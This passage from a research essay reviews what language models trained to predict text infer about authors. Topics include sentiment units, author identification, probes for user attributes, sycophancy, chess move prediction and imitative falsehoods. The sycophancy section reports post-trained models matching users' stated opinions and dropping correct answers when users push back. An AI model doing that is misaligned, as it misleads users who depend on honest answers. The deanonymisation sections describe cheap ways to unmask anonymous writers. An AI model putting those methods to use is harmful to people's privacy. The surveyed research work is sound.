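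These savings probably overstate what a predictor could achieve by itself, because the model that wrote the notes had seen the text they were meant to predict. The filter removed direct giveaways, but a note can still hint at the right topic among several reasonable ones. Que and colleagues also trained two models with 680 million parameters, one on text with notes and one on text without them. Training with notes raised scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by up to 2.1 percentage points, but lowered scores on all three programming tests by 1.8 to 2.7 points. The researchers suggested that notes in the middle of code disrupt its structure.

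Most of the evidence comes from mathematical or technical text, where the author has often left out a derivation that any competent reader can reconstruct. In a letter or a novel, the missing thought is more likely to be a motive, a memory or a choice between two phrasings. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that added reasoning helps with general web text too, but they don't separate arguments from stories or personal writing.

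### Useful thoughts and the author's thoughts

Even in the proof about odd numbers, a thought that helps prediction need not be the author's. The author may have factored n² − 1 into (n − 1)(n + 1), two consecutive even numbers, one of which is a multiple of 4, or may have remembered the result from school. Each route leads to "8". As with the two ways of predicting the child's wrong answer, log loss therefore favours the author's route only if later text depends on it, for example by mentioning k.

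The generated thoughts also don't look much like records of someone writing. Ruan and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to provide background knowledge and step-by-step reasoning in concise language, and described its output as a proxy for human thoughts. The output contains few of the false starts we would expect from a real author. Que and colleagues asked for third-person notes in the style of a commentary.

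Dong and colleagues' model, which learned from the reward alone, took yet another approach. In one example, a text on vectors breaks off after "go over some". The model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", using the formatting of the headings and what educational materials usually do after explaining a formula. The author presumably knew what they were about to explain, so the model's reasoning is closer to that of an editor restoring a damaged page. It draws on the conventions of people who write textbooks, so it still concerns human behaviour, but it doesn't retrace the author's thinking.

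Measuring how close generated thoughts come to real ones requires a record of what people were thinking. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used such a record from ten students who spoke their thoughts while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to produce the next one as a novice would. They compared 630 real remarks with the generated ones, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the numerical representations of two remarks' meanings point in the same direction.

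The average similarity was only 0.16, rising to 0.19 when the model also received the problem, the student's earlier inputs and the tutor's feedback. The generated remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. After a student said "Two atoms", for example, the model set out a solution to the whole problem. The generated remarks were too coherent, and the extra context made this worse.

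The low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same step. GPT-4.1 is also a post-trained assistant that was given only a minimal instruction, and it had not been trained to infer thoughts by any of the methods above. A base model might do better, because base models fit human dialogue much more closely. Still, the study shows that a capable model can produce fluent, relevant reasoning that differs greatly from what a person was thinking.

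Ruan, Zelikman, Dong, Hatamizadeh, Kim, Que and their colleagues judged generated thoughts by their effect on prediction or test scores, and did not compare them with authors' drafts or notes. A direct test could use documents whose authors recorded their thinking as they wrote. Researchers would measure how much these notes lower the loss on the finished text, then check whether training on generated thoughts makes a model better at predicting the notes. If the model got better at predicting the text but not the notes, it would have learned to reason about the subject without learning how the author reasoned about it.

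## What language models infer about who wrote a text

Language models can infer a lot about who wrote a text. A small 2017 network tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and current chatbots can name the writer of an unsigned text. But most of the models studied are post-trained assistants, so it is often unclear how much of this ability comes from predictive training.

### The sentiment neuron

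Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM to predict the next byte, roughly a character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data had no labels marking which reviews were favourable. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the network's 4,096 internal units to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A cut-off on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units.

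To test whether the unit affected the network's output, the researchers held it at a fixed value while the network wrote new reviews. With the unit fixed at one end of its range, the network wrote praise, including "Best hammock ever!" With it fixed at the other end, the network complained about blank packages and broken products, though some of these negative reviews still contained favourable sentences.

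The unit's value changes within a review depending on the passage the network has just processed, so it seems to track the current tone of the text more than a settled fact about the reviewer. The network's knowledge was also narrow. On reviews of local businesses, more labelled examples hardly improved the classifier, perhaps because the network had been trained only on product reviews and had learned little about things like hospitality. Still, the network was trained only to predict text, so this is unusually clean evidence that predictive training can produce a feature for an author's attitude.

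### Personal attributes of Reddit users

Six years later, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether language models could infer facts about people from their Reddit comments. They gave nine models 520 profiles containing 5,814 comments and asked for eight attributes, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, with location at 86.2%. GPT-4 inferred from one illustrative comment, a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", that the writer lived in Melbourne.

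"Right" here means that GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, who read the profiles and labelled them by hand. The researchers could see which Reddit community each comment came from, which the models could not, and they could search the web for the hardest cases. They kept only the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, and they had chosen communities where people tend to reveal personal details. The 85.5% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could match a careful human reader, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would be right about a random Reddit user.

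Some of the comments also stated the answers outright. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, GPT-4's accuracy on the easiest labels fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, because the tool removed these statements. On the hardest labels it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, although there were fewer than 25 of these labels. Accuracy on location was still about 55% after the tool had deleted every place name it detected, leaving indirect evidence such as regional slang.

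Larger models did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. This fits the idea that larger predictors learn rarer clues, but larger models also follow instructions better and store more information about the world, which might also explain the difference.

### Naming a writer from 125 words

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7, a newly released Anthropic model, 125 words from her own unpublished column about a foreign television series and asked who had written them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, The Argument). Claude gave the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface that programmers use, so it probably didn't rely on her account details. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application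 essay she had written 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel.

Other people soon tried this. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, which the model may have read during training. One of Piper's readers tested her passages and at first got other names. Most were writers the reader had listed in the chatbot's settings, and after the reader deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. An online bibliography, *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), has since added reports of the same model naming Olli Järviniemi and a writer called Linch. We can't estimate a success rate from such reports, because people the model fails to name have less reason to post about it.

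Piper also reported failures. Claude couldn't name friends of hers who had published little under their own names, but when she gave it a friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. She thought that friends pick up each other's writing habits, in which case the model had recognised the social circle but not the person. Another reader suggested instead that Piper is known for setting models this puzzle, which makes her a good guess whenever someone poses it.

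### Large tests of author identification

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) replaced these anecdotes with measurements in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Their largest set was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The conference had never published the reviews or disclosed who wrote each one, so no model could have memorised the answers.

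Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, which 3,342 people had written. The figure was 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Letting Fable 5.2 choose from the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. The model also found the username behind 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments, and behind 69% of those by users with over 500 posts in the same community in the past year.

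A model may fail to name a text's author even when it has the information to do so. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the Reddit comments when used through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compared with 14 through the API. People who try this in a chatbot may therefore get very different results from the same model.

A short text can be enough because small differences in predictability add up. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, showed this with the books of eight authors. They trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on each author's work, and each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Suppose that author A's model has a loss of $L_A$ bits per token on an unsigned text of $N$ tokens, and author B's has a loss of $L_B$. If the two authors were equally likely beforehand and both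 models are accurate, Bayes' rule puts the odds in favour of A at

$$2^{N(L_B - L_A)}.$$

A difference of 0.05 bits per token is too small to notice in one sentence, but over 250 tokens it adds up to 12.5 bits, or odds of almost 6,000 to 1. That is more than the 11.7 bits needed to pick one person out of 3,342 equally likely reviewers. Knowing the author usually saved more than 0.05 bits per token in Delasalles and colleagues' experiments, so a page of text could plausibly carry enough information to identify its writer.

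### Topic, style and familiarity

A model might name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this by giving Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asking it to name two researchers who work on that problem. One of the two was an author for 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when the model was given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author for 76% of the papers.

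Broad topic therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, but the rest isn't necessarily due to style. A full paper also reveals which methods and datasets its authors use and often whose work they cite. Among 1,559 published peer reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest.

Rewriting a text separates style from content better. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rephrase texts to disguise the author while keeping the meaning, then tested models on the rephrased texts.

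| Texts | Model guessing the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers | Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Wording seems to matter most in the reviews, where accuracy fell by more than half, and very little in papers, where the content reveals who wrote them. These are rough estimates, since a rewrite can leave traces of the original style and obscure some of the content.

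The models' own explanations mix the two. For a signed review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about growth and happiness, and British spelling. For a story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited sentence fragments and sentences beginning with "For". These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer. Piper thought the ones she received were mostly nonsense. Desai and colleagues found that nearly 96% of the checkable claims in a sample of explanations were true, but a true claim about an author may still have played no part in the guess.

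Whichever clues a model uses, it can only name an author it has come across before. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 only a reviewer's name and asked how familiar it was, the answer predicted how well the model could identify that person's reviews. It named the writer of 76% of reviews by people it gave the top rating of 3, and none by people it rated 0. A model could recognise a familiar person's writing from their spelling, favourite phrases and research specialty, without knowing what they believe or how they think.

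### Linking anonymous accounts

Language models can also identify people who haven't written enough to be recognisable, if those people mention facts about their lives. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a project involving ETH Zurich and Anthropic, tested this on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. One model summarised each person's posts into a profile, and the researchers removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for each person. It correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest.

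They also tried the method on 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their research with a chatbot. Anthropic had published the transcripts with some details removed. The agent gave 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 of them correct, though they had no official list to check against.

Lermen and colleagues note that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most anonymous users, and that a skilled investigator could use the same clues. The main change is the cost, at $1 to $4 per person. This is weaker evidence than the ICML reviews for what predictive training teaches a model about authors, because much of the work consists of reading stated facts, such as a person's employer and past projects, and looking them up.

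### Probes for the user's attributes

A model that can correctly guess something about an author when asked may not keep track of the author otherwise. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for evidence of such tracking inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, a post-trained chatbot. They used language models to write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class, then trained linear probes to recover these attributes from the chatbot's activations.

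On unseen conversations of the same kind, the probes were 94% to 98% accurate. For these probes, the researchers added the start of a sentence about the user, such as "I think the age of this user is", and read the activations at its end. A second set of probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's own last message, was still 91% to 96% accurate, so the information was present even without this prompting.

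Chen and colleagues then used the second set to change the model's activations while it answered questions such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They asked 30 questions for each of the four attributes, steering the chatbot towards contrasting users. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the intended users at least 93% of the time. Some effects were less obvious. The chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's social class to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

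The evidence from real users is weaker. Nineteen people chatted with the system while the researchers compared the probes' output with what participants had said about themselves. After six turns the probes were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. However, every participant had at least a college degree, and nearly all were adults under 35. Assuming nobody was over 64, a program that always guessed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored about 86%. The probes were trained on conversations that language models wrote to fit a label, so they may partly detect stereotypes. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the probe was classifying him as female.

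Later studies have found other information about writers and speakers in language models. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, found representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fan and colleagues' probes for Guardian journalists are closer to authorship in the ordinary sense, and they worked on models trained only to predict text.

### Answers that match the user's views

If a model infers what a user believes, it may adjust its answers to agree, a tendency known as sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced a test that measures this for opinions. Each prompt contains a short first-person biography of an imaginary user, including their views, followed by a two-choice question on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, so random guessing gives about 50%.

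According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with the user, and that training on human preferences neither strengthened nor weakened this. But in 2023 the researcher nostalgebraist put the same questions about language research to OpenAI's base models and found little or no such tendency.

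Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran the test on three open models at successive stages of training:

| Model | Base model | After training on example answers | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 93.5% |

About half of the final models' agreement above chance was therefore present after predictive training alone. People who describe their politics usually answer political questions consistently with them, so a base model that treats the whole passage as one person's writing should predict a matching answer, even if it has no tendency to flatter. Post-training adds the rest, but the table doesn't show whether it strengthens the same inference or teaches the model to please users.

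Yao and colleagues tried to separate being influenced by a claim from having had no firm answer to begin with. They gave 13 versions of models from five families multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence endorsing a particular option. Let $\hat{a}$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the option that the sentence endorses. The model's lead for its own answer is

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x),$$

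and the influence of the sentence is the amount by which it reduces this gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the other option 0.15, the gap is 2 bits. If both have a probability of 0.4 after someone endorses the other option, the sentence has removed all 2 bits. The same push would leave a more confident model's answer unchanged, so counting changed answers can make two equally suggestible models look different.

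On this measure, every base model already took account of who was speaking. A professor's claim influenced it more than a claim from someone unreliable, and it ranked sources in the same order as its post-trained versions did. The tendency to give in during a conversation came from post-training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

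A user's stated opinion seems to affect a model's answers much more than their stated expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, but describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. This does not necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues, who compared more extreme cases, such as a specialist professor and a person who is nearly always wrong, and could detect shifts too small to change an answer.

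### How much comes from predictive training

Models trained only to predict text provide direct evidence about inferring sentiment and matching a user's opinions. The main results on naming authors and inferring personal attributes come from assistants, and none of the studies compared an assistant with its own base model.

Learning to predict text probably gives a model most of the knowledge it needs to name an author. Many web pages give the writer's name after the text, so log loss directly rewards a model for working out the name. On many forums, the username comes first, and the model is rewarded for using it to predict the text. An ideal predictor reduces its total log loss by the same amount in both cases, because a text carries exactly as much information about its author's name as the name does about the text.

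Desai and colleagues found some evidence that models have learned the connection between usernames and writing styles in both directions. They gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a community, and asked it to write two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written them. It recognised at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments. It recognised none for the 149 accounts that were unfamiliar and that it had never recognised. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a human reader might not find them convincing.

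Post-training probably helps to bring this knowledge out, because models learn to reason at length mostly through post-training. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% with little reasoning to 38% with the maximum amount, whereas on very familiar accounts it was about 90% either way. Asking a model a question can also miss information that its probabilities contain. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities that language models gave to words to judge whether two texts had the same author, which worked much better than asking models of similar size directly.

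Researchers could use a similar method to make the missing comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. They could give both models the same unsigned texts, each followed by "Posted by", and compare the probability each assigns to the real author's name. If the base model did about as well as the post-trained one, predictive training would have been enough to produce the ability to identify authors.

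## Predicting human skill and human mistakes

A good predictor of human text has to predict people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. In most writing this is hard to measure, because there is no agreed best sentence to compare with the one the author wrote. In chess, programs called engines provide such a standard, because they play far better than any person and can evaluate every move. Websites have also recorded billions of games, along with a measure of each player's strength. When a player blunders, log loss rewards a predictor for expecting the blunder rather than the best move. Researchers can therefore use chess to test Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a mistake takes more than being prone to it.

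### Strong engines and human moves

Chess websites give each player a rating, which goes up after a win and down after a loss. On Lichess, the source of most of the data described here, the average rating is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues tested whether chess engines can predict the moves of players at nine levels, rated from the 1100s to the 1900s. They used about 500,000 positions per level and left out the first few moves of each game, which players often memorise. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, chose the human's move 33% to 41% of the time. Programmers usually weaken Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it looks, but the strongest versions were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including weak ones. Leela, a neural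 network that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%, and none of its versions predicted one level of player much better than the others.

The researchers then trained nine networks of Leela's type, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players at a single level.

| Model | Highest accuracy | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100s | 50.8% | 1200s |
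| Maia trained on 1500s | 52.2% | 1700s |
| Maia trained on 1900s | 52.9% | 1900s |
| Strongest Leela | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Strongest Stockfish | 41.1% | 1900s |

Each Maia network was most accurate on players rated near the level it had trained on, and less accurate the further their ratings were from that level. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders, although all the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones. Letting Maia look ahead, which makes chess engines stronger, lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

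Some blunders depend more on the position than on the player. Another network predicted whether the next move would be a blunder, on a test set where half of the moves were. It was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that many people had faced, the best network predicted whether more than 10% of those players had blundered. It was right for 76.9% of these positions, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

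### What a player's rating adds

Nine separate networks can give inconsistent predictions, such as a blunder at one rating level, the right move at the next and a blunder again above that. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single network that receives both players' ratings. It matched 53.3% of human moves on average, compared with 51.4% for the best of the older networks. Perplexity fell from 4.67 to 4.07, or about 0.2 fewer bits per move. Its predicted probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original Maia.

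Changing the rating of the player to move changed Maia-2's top prediction in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%. The most likely move is therefore usually the same for a beginner and an expert. Still, assuming the wrong skill level makes predictions less accurate. For players rated above 2000, the original Maia model trained on players rated in the 1100s matched 45.9% of moves, while the one trained on players rated in the 1900s matched 53.2%.

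Tang and colleagues also used probes to test how well Maia-2's activations encode Stockfish's assessment of a position. The assessment was easier to recover before the network incorporated the player's rating than afterwards. After that point, it was harder to recover for weaker players than for stronger ones. They suggest that the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, it assesses a position better than the player it is predicting and then discards part of that assessment, which fits Yudkowsky's example of the actress.

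Maia and Maia-2 learn from moves without an explicit account of how players think. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) adds such an account and reports a 25% improvement over its baseline, Maia. A gain that large would suggest that training on moves alone misses much of what determines them.

### Recognising individual players

Players with the same rating can have different styles. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network to place games by the same player close together and games by different players far apart. Given 100 games by an unnamed player and 100 by each of 2,844 candidates, it identified the right player 98% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from habitual openings, since a simple comparison of opening moves scored 93%. When the researchers removed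 the first 15 moves of every game, the network still scored 86%, while the simple comparison fell to about 24%.

The network identified 92.6% of players even when all the candidates had ratings close to 1900, so differences in skill don't explain the result. Its accuracy was lower for top players, at 31%, perhaps because it had trained only on amateurs.

This network was trained specifically to tell people apart, so its success shows that the moves contain information about the player, but not that a move predictor would learn it. An earlier method came closer to testing that. Researchers trained a separate move predictor for each of 400 players and picked the one that best predicted the unsigned games, much as Stropkay and colleagues did with books. This identified 55% of players, compared with 95% for the new network. Good move prediction seems to capture part of a player's style but miss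 a lot that would identify them.

### A language model that infers the players' rating

Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, asked whether a model infers ratings it isn't given. He trained a 50-million-parameter transformer to predict, one character at a time, the written moves of 16 million Lichess games (e.g. "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). The model received no rules, board or ratings. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300.

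A probe identified the contents of 99.6% of the squares from the model's activations, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen edited the activations to delete a piece the model was about to move. Afterwards, 92% of its moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 41% without the edit.

Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 partway through a game with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Those two groups exclude the middle of the range, where most players are. A probe that estimated the exact rating was off by 150 points on average, only a moderate improvement on the 215 points for an untrained network.

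Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the averages as a "skill vector". Adding it to the activations should make the model play more like a strong player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He tested this by having the model play Stockfish at its weakest setting, from the normal starting position and from positions reached by 20 random moves.

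| Starting position | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The drop after subtracting the vector is weak evidence, because almost any interference can make a network play worse. An improvement is much harder to get by accident. Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like the work of terrible players, so the model predicts more terrible moves. The rating probe supports this, because it classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Much of the model's bad play after a random opening therefore came from predicting how weak players would move, even though it could play considerably better.

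### How imitation can outplay its sources

A model trained only to imitate people can play chess better than any of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with three transformers, each trained on Lichess games by players rated no higher than a fixed limit. The models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers changed how the program picks moves from the model's probabilities.

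Normally, the program draws each move at random according to those probabilities. To sample at a temperature $\tau$, the program first raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and near 0 the program almost always picks the likeliest.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. An ideal predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.16 and 0.01 before rescaling, so the model plays the best move with probability 0.16/0.22, or 73%. At temperatures near 0, it almost always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the mistakes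 split the remaining votes.

Now suppose the position contains a trap. Again, 40% find the best move, but 50% fall into the trap and 10% make one other mistake.

| Chance of playing the best move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six scattered mistakes | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One popular trap | 40% | 38% | 0% |

With a popular trap, voting makes the model worse than a typical player. Low temperature removes errors only when people make different ones.

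Zhang and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of its sources if all of them are equally likely to face each position. Its moves are a mixture of theirs, so its average result is the average of their results. Log loss is lowest when the model reproduces each blunder as often as humans make it, so a model that outplays its sources at low temperature has still learned their mistakes.

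In the experiments, a low temperature helped mostly in a few positions. It raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until making one serious mistake.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data weren't diverse enough. In common positions, players' choices were less varied in the datasets with higher rating limits. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player isn't simply a 2000-rated player who slips. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models and on common positions, mostly in openings and endgames. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas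 beyond those of human experts.

### Combining what different people know

Voting is only one way for a model to outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguished three ways and tested each with a fictional world of people and places. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world, and language models trained on the paragraphs had to complete facts about it.

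The first way, called skill denoising, is for the model to act as a vote among the experts. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model was right more than 80% of the time.

In skill selection, the model relies on whoever is likely to know. People write more about subjects they understand, so a legal question in the training data is more likely to come with a lawyer's answer. In the mixture formula, this gives lawyers more weight on legal questions. Let $r_a(x)$ be the quality of expert $a$'s answer to question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ the probability that $a$ is the one who answers it in the data. For a model to beat two experts $a$ and $b$ this way, it must be true that

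$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

For selection to work, experts who write more about a question must tend to answer it better. When experts mostly kept to what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough of them, even though each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Selection can therefore work even when most people share a misconception, a case where voting fails.

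In skill generalisation, a model combines facts when no single expert knows all of them. For example, one expert might know which country a person comes from, and another might know that country's capital. The model completed 34% of such combinations, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it completed over 60%.

### Misconceptions in text

Many errors in ordinary text resemble the popular trap. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They distinguished two reasons why a model might answer falsely. One is that it has not learned a skill well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The other is that the false answer is common in the training data, so learning the data better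 makes the model more likely to give it. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood.

The best model tested on the TruthfulQA benchmark, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

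Factors other than imitation contributed to this decline. Lin and colleagues had dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put models like it at a disadvantage. Smaller models also gave more uninformative answers, which counted as truthful. To check whether the form of the questions caused the decline, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, so the misconceptions seem to have caused much of the decline.

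A model learns from what people write, which can be less accurate than what they believe. Almost everyone knows that a smashed mirror leaves broken glass, but few people write it down. The superstition that it brings bad luck appears in many stories and lists. The models answered at a temperature of 0, so they gave the answer that their training data made most likely.

According to *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), a 2022 follow-up by Wei and colleagues found that truthfulness fell with model size only up to a point and then rose again. This is consistent with the explanation based on imitation, because a better predictor should learn misconceptions more thoroughly but also get better at recognising contexts in which the writer would answer correctly. Which effect is larger can change with size.

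### Representing an error and making it

A model can represent an error as someone else's or make the error itself. A single wrong answer doesn't show which, but a model that attributes the error to the speaker can answer correctly when someone else seems to be speaking, while a model making its own error is wrong whoever is speaking. Adding the skill vector to Karvonen's model recovered much of the strength it lost after random moves, which suggests it had played badly largely because it represented weak players. GPT-3's wrong answer for 1,241 times 123 looks more like an error of its own.

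Joshi and colleagues proposed that language models group sources by how truthful they are. Sources that are usually right, such as encyclopedias, health agencies and serious newspapers, share features like a formal style. A model that represents this group as a truthful "persona" could predict that its members will also be right about a new subject. This would extend skill selection, because the model would rely on a source's general reliability as well as its expertise in the subject.

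They first tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using the TruthfulQA questions. A probe read Alpaca's activations at the end of each question, before the model began to answer, and predicted whether the answer would be truthful. Its predictions were better than chance but far from reliable, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

Then they trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. By human judgement, its share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers lowered it to 7%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. The model must therefore have learned something more general than the training facts. That could be a truthful persona, but it could also be a habit of answering "no", which is often correct in TruthfulQA. On a separate set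 of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that training can make a model generally less truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can make one more truthful.

Joshi and colleagues got clearer results from a toy experiment. They invented arithmetic symbols that each had a true and a false meaning, and trained small transformers on equations labelled with the name of the source that wrote them. For example, if a symbol's true meaning is addition and its false one is subtraction, a truthful source usually gives 5 for 3 and 2, and an untruthful source usually gives 1. In one version of the data, some sources were truthful about nearly every symbol and others about almost none. In the other, each source was truthful about a different handful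 of symbols. Only models trained on the first version reliably predicted that a truthful source would use the true meaning of a symbol that source had never used before.

The researchers also used probes to look for the two possible answers inside the model just before it responded. The probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, whether or not the source was truthful. Probes for answers to an unrelated operation succeeded at most 48% of the time. The model seems to compute both answers and then choose the one that suits the source, as it would need to do to attribute an error to someone. But each equation named its source, and both answers were about equally easy to compute. On the web, a model has to work out the source, and a popular falsehood may be much easier to learn than the truth.

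### Where cognitive biases come from

People also make systematic errors of judgement, called cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. Language models show similar biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether these biases come from predictive training or from later training on example instructions and answers.

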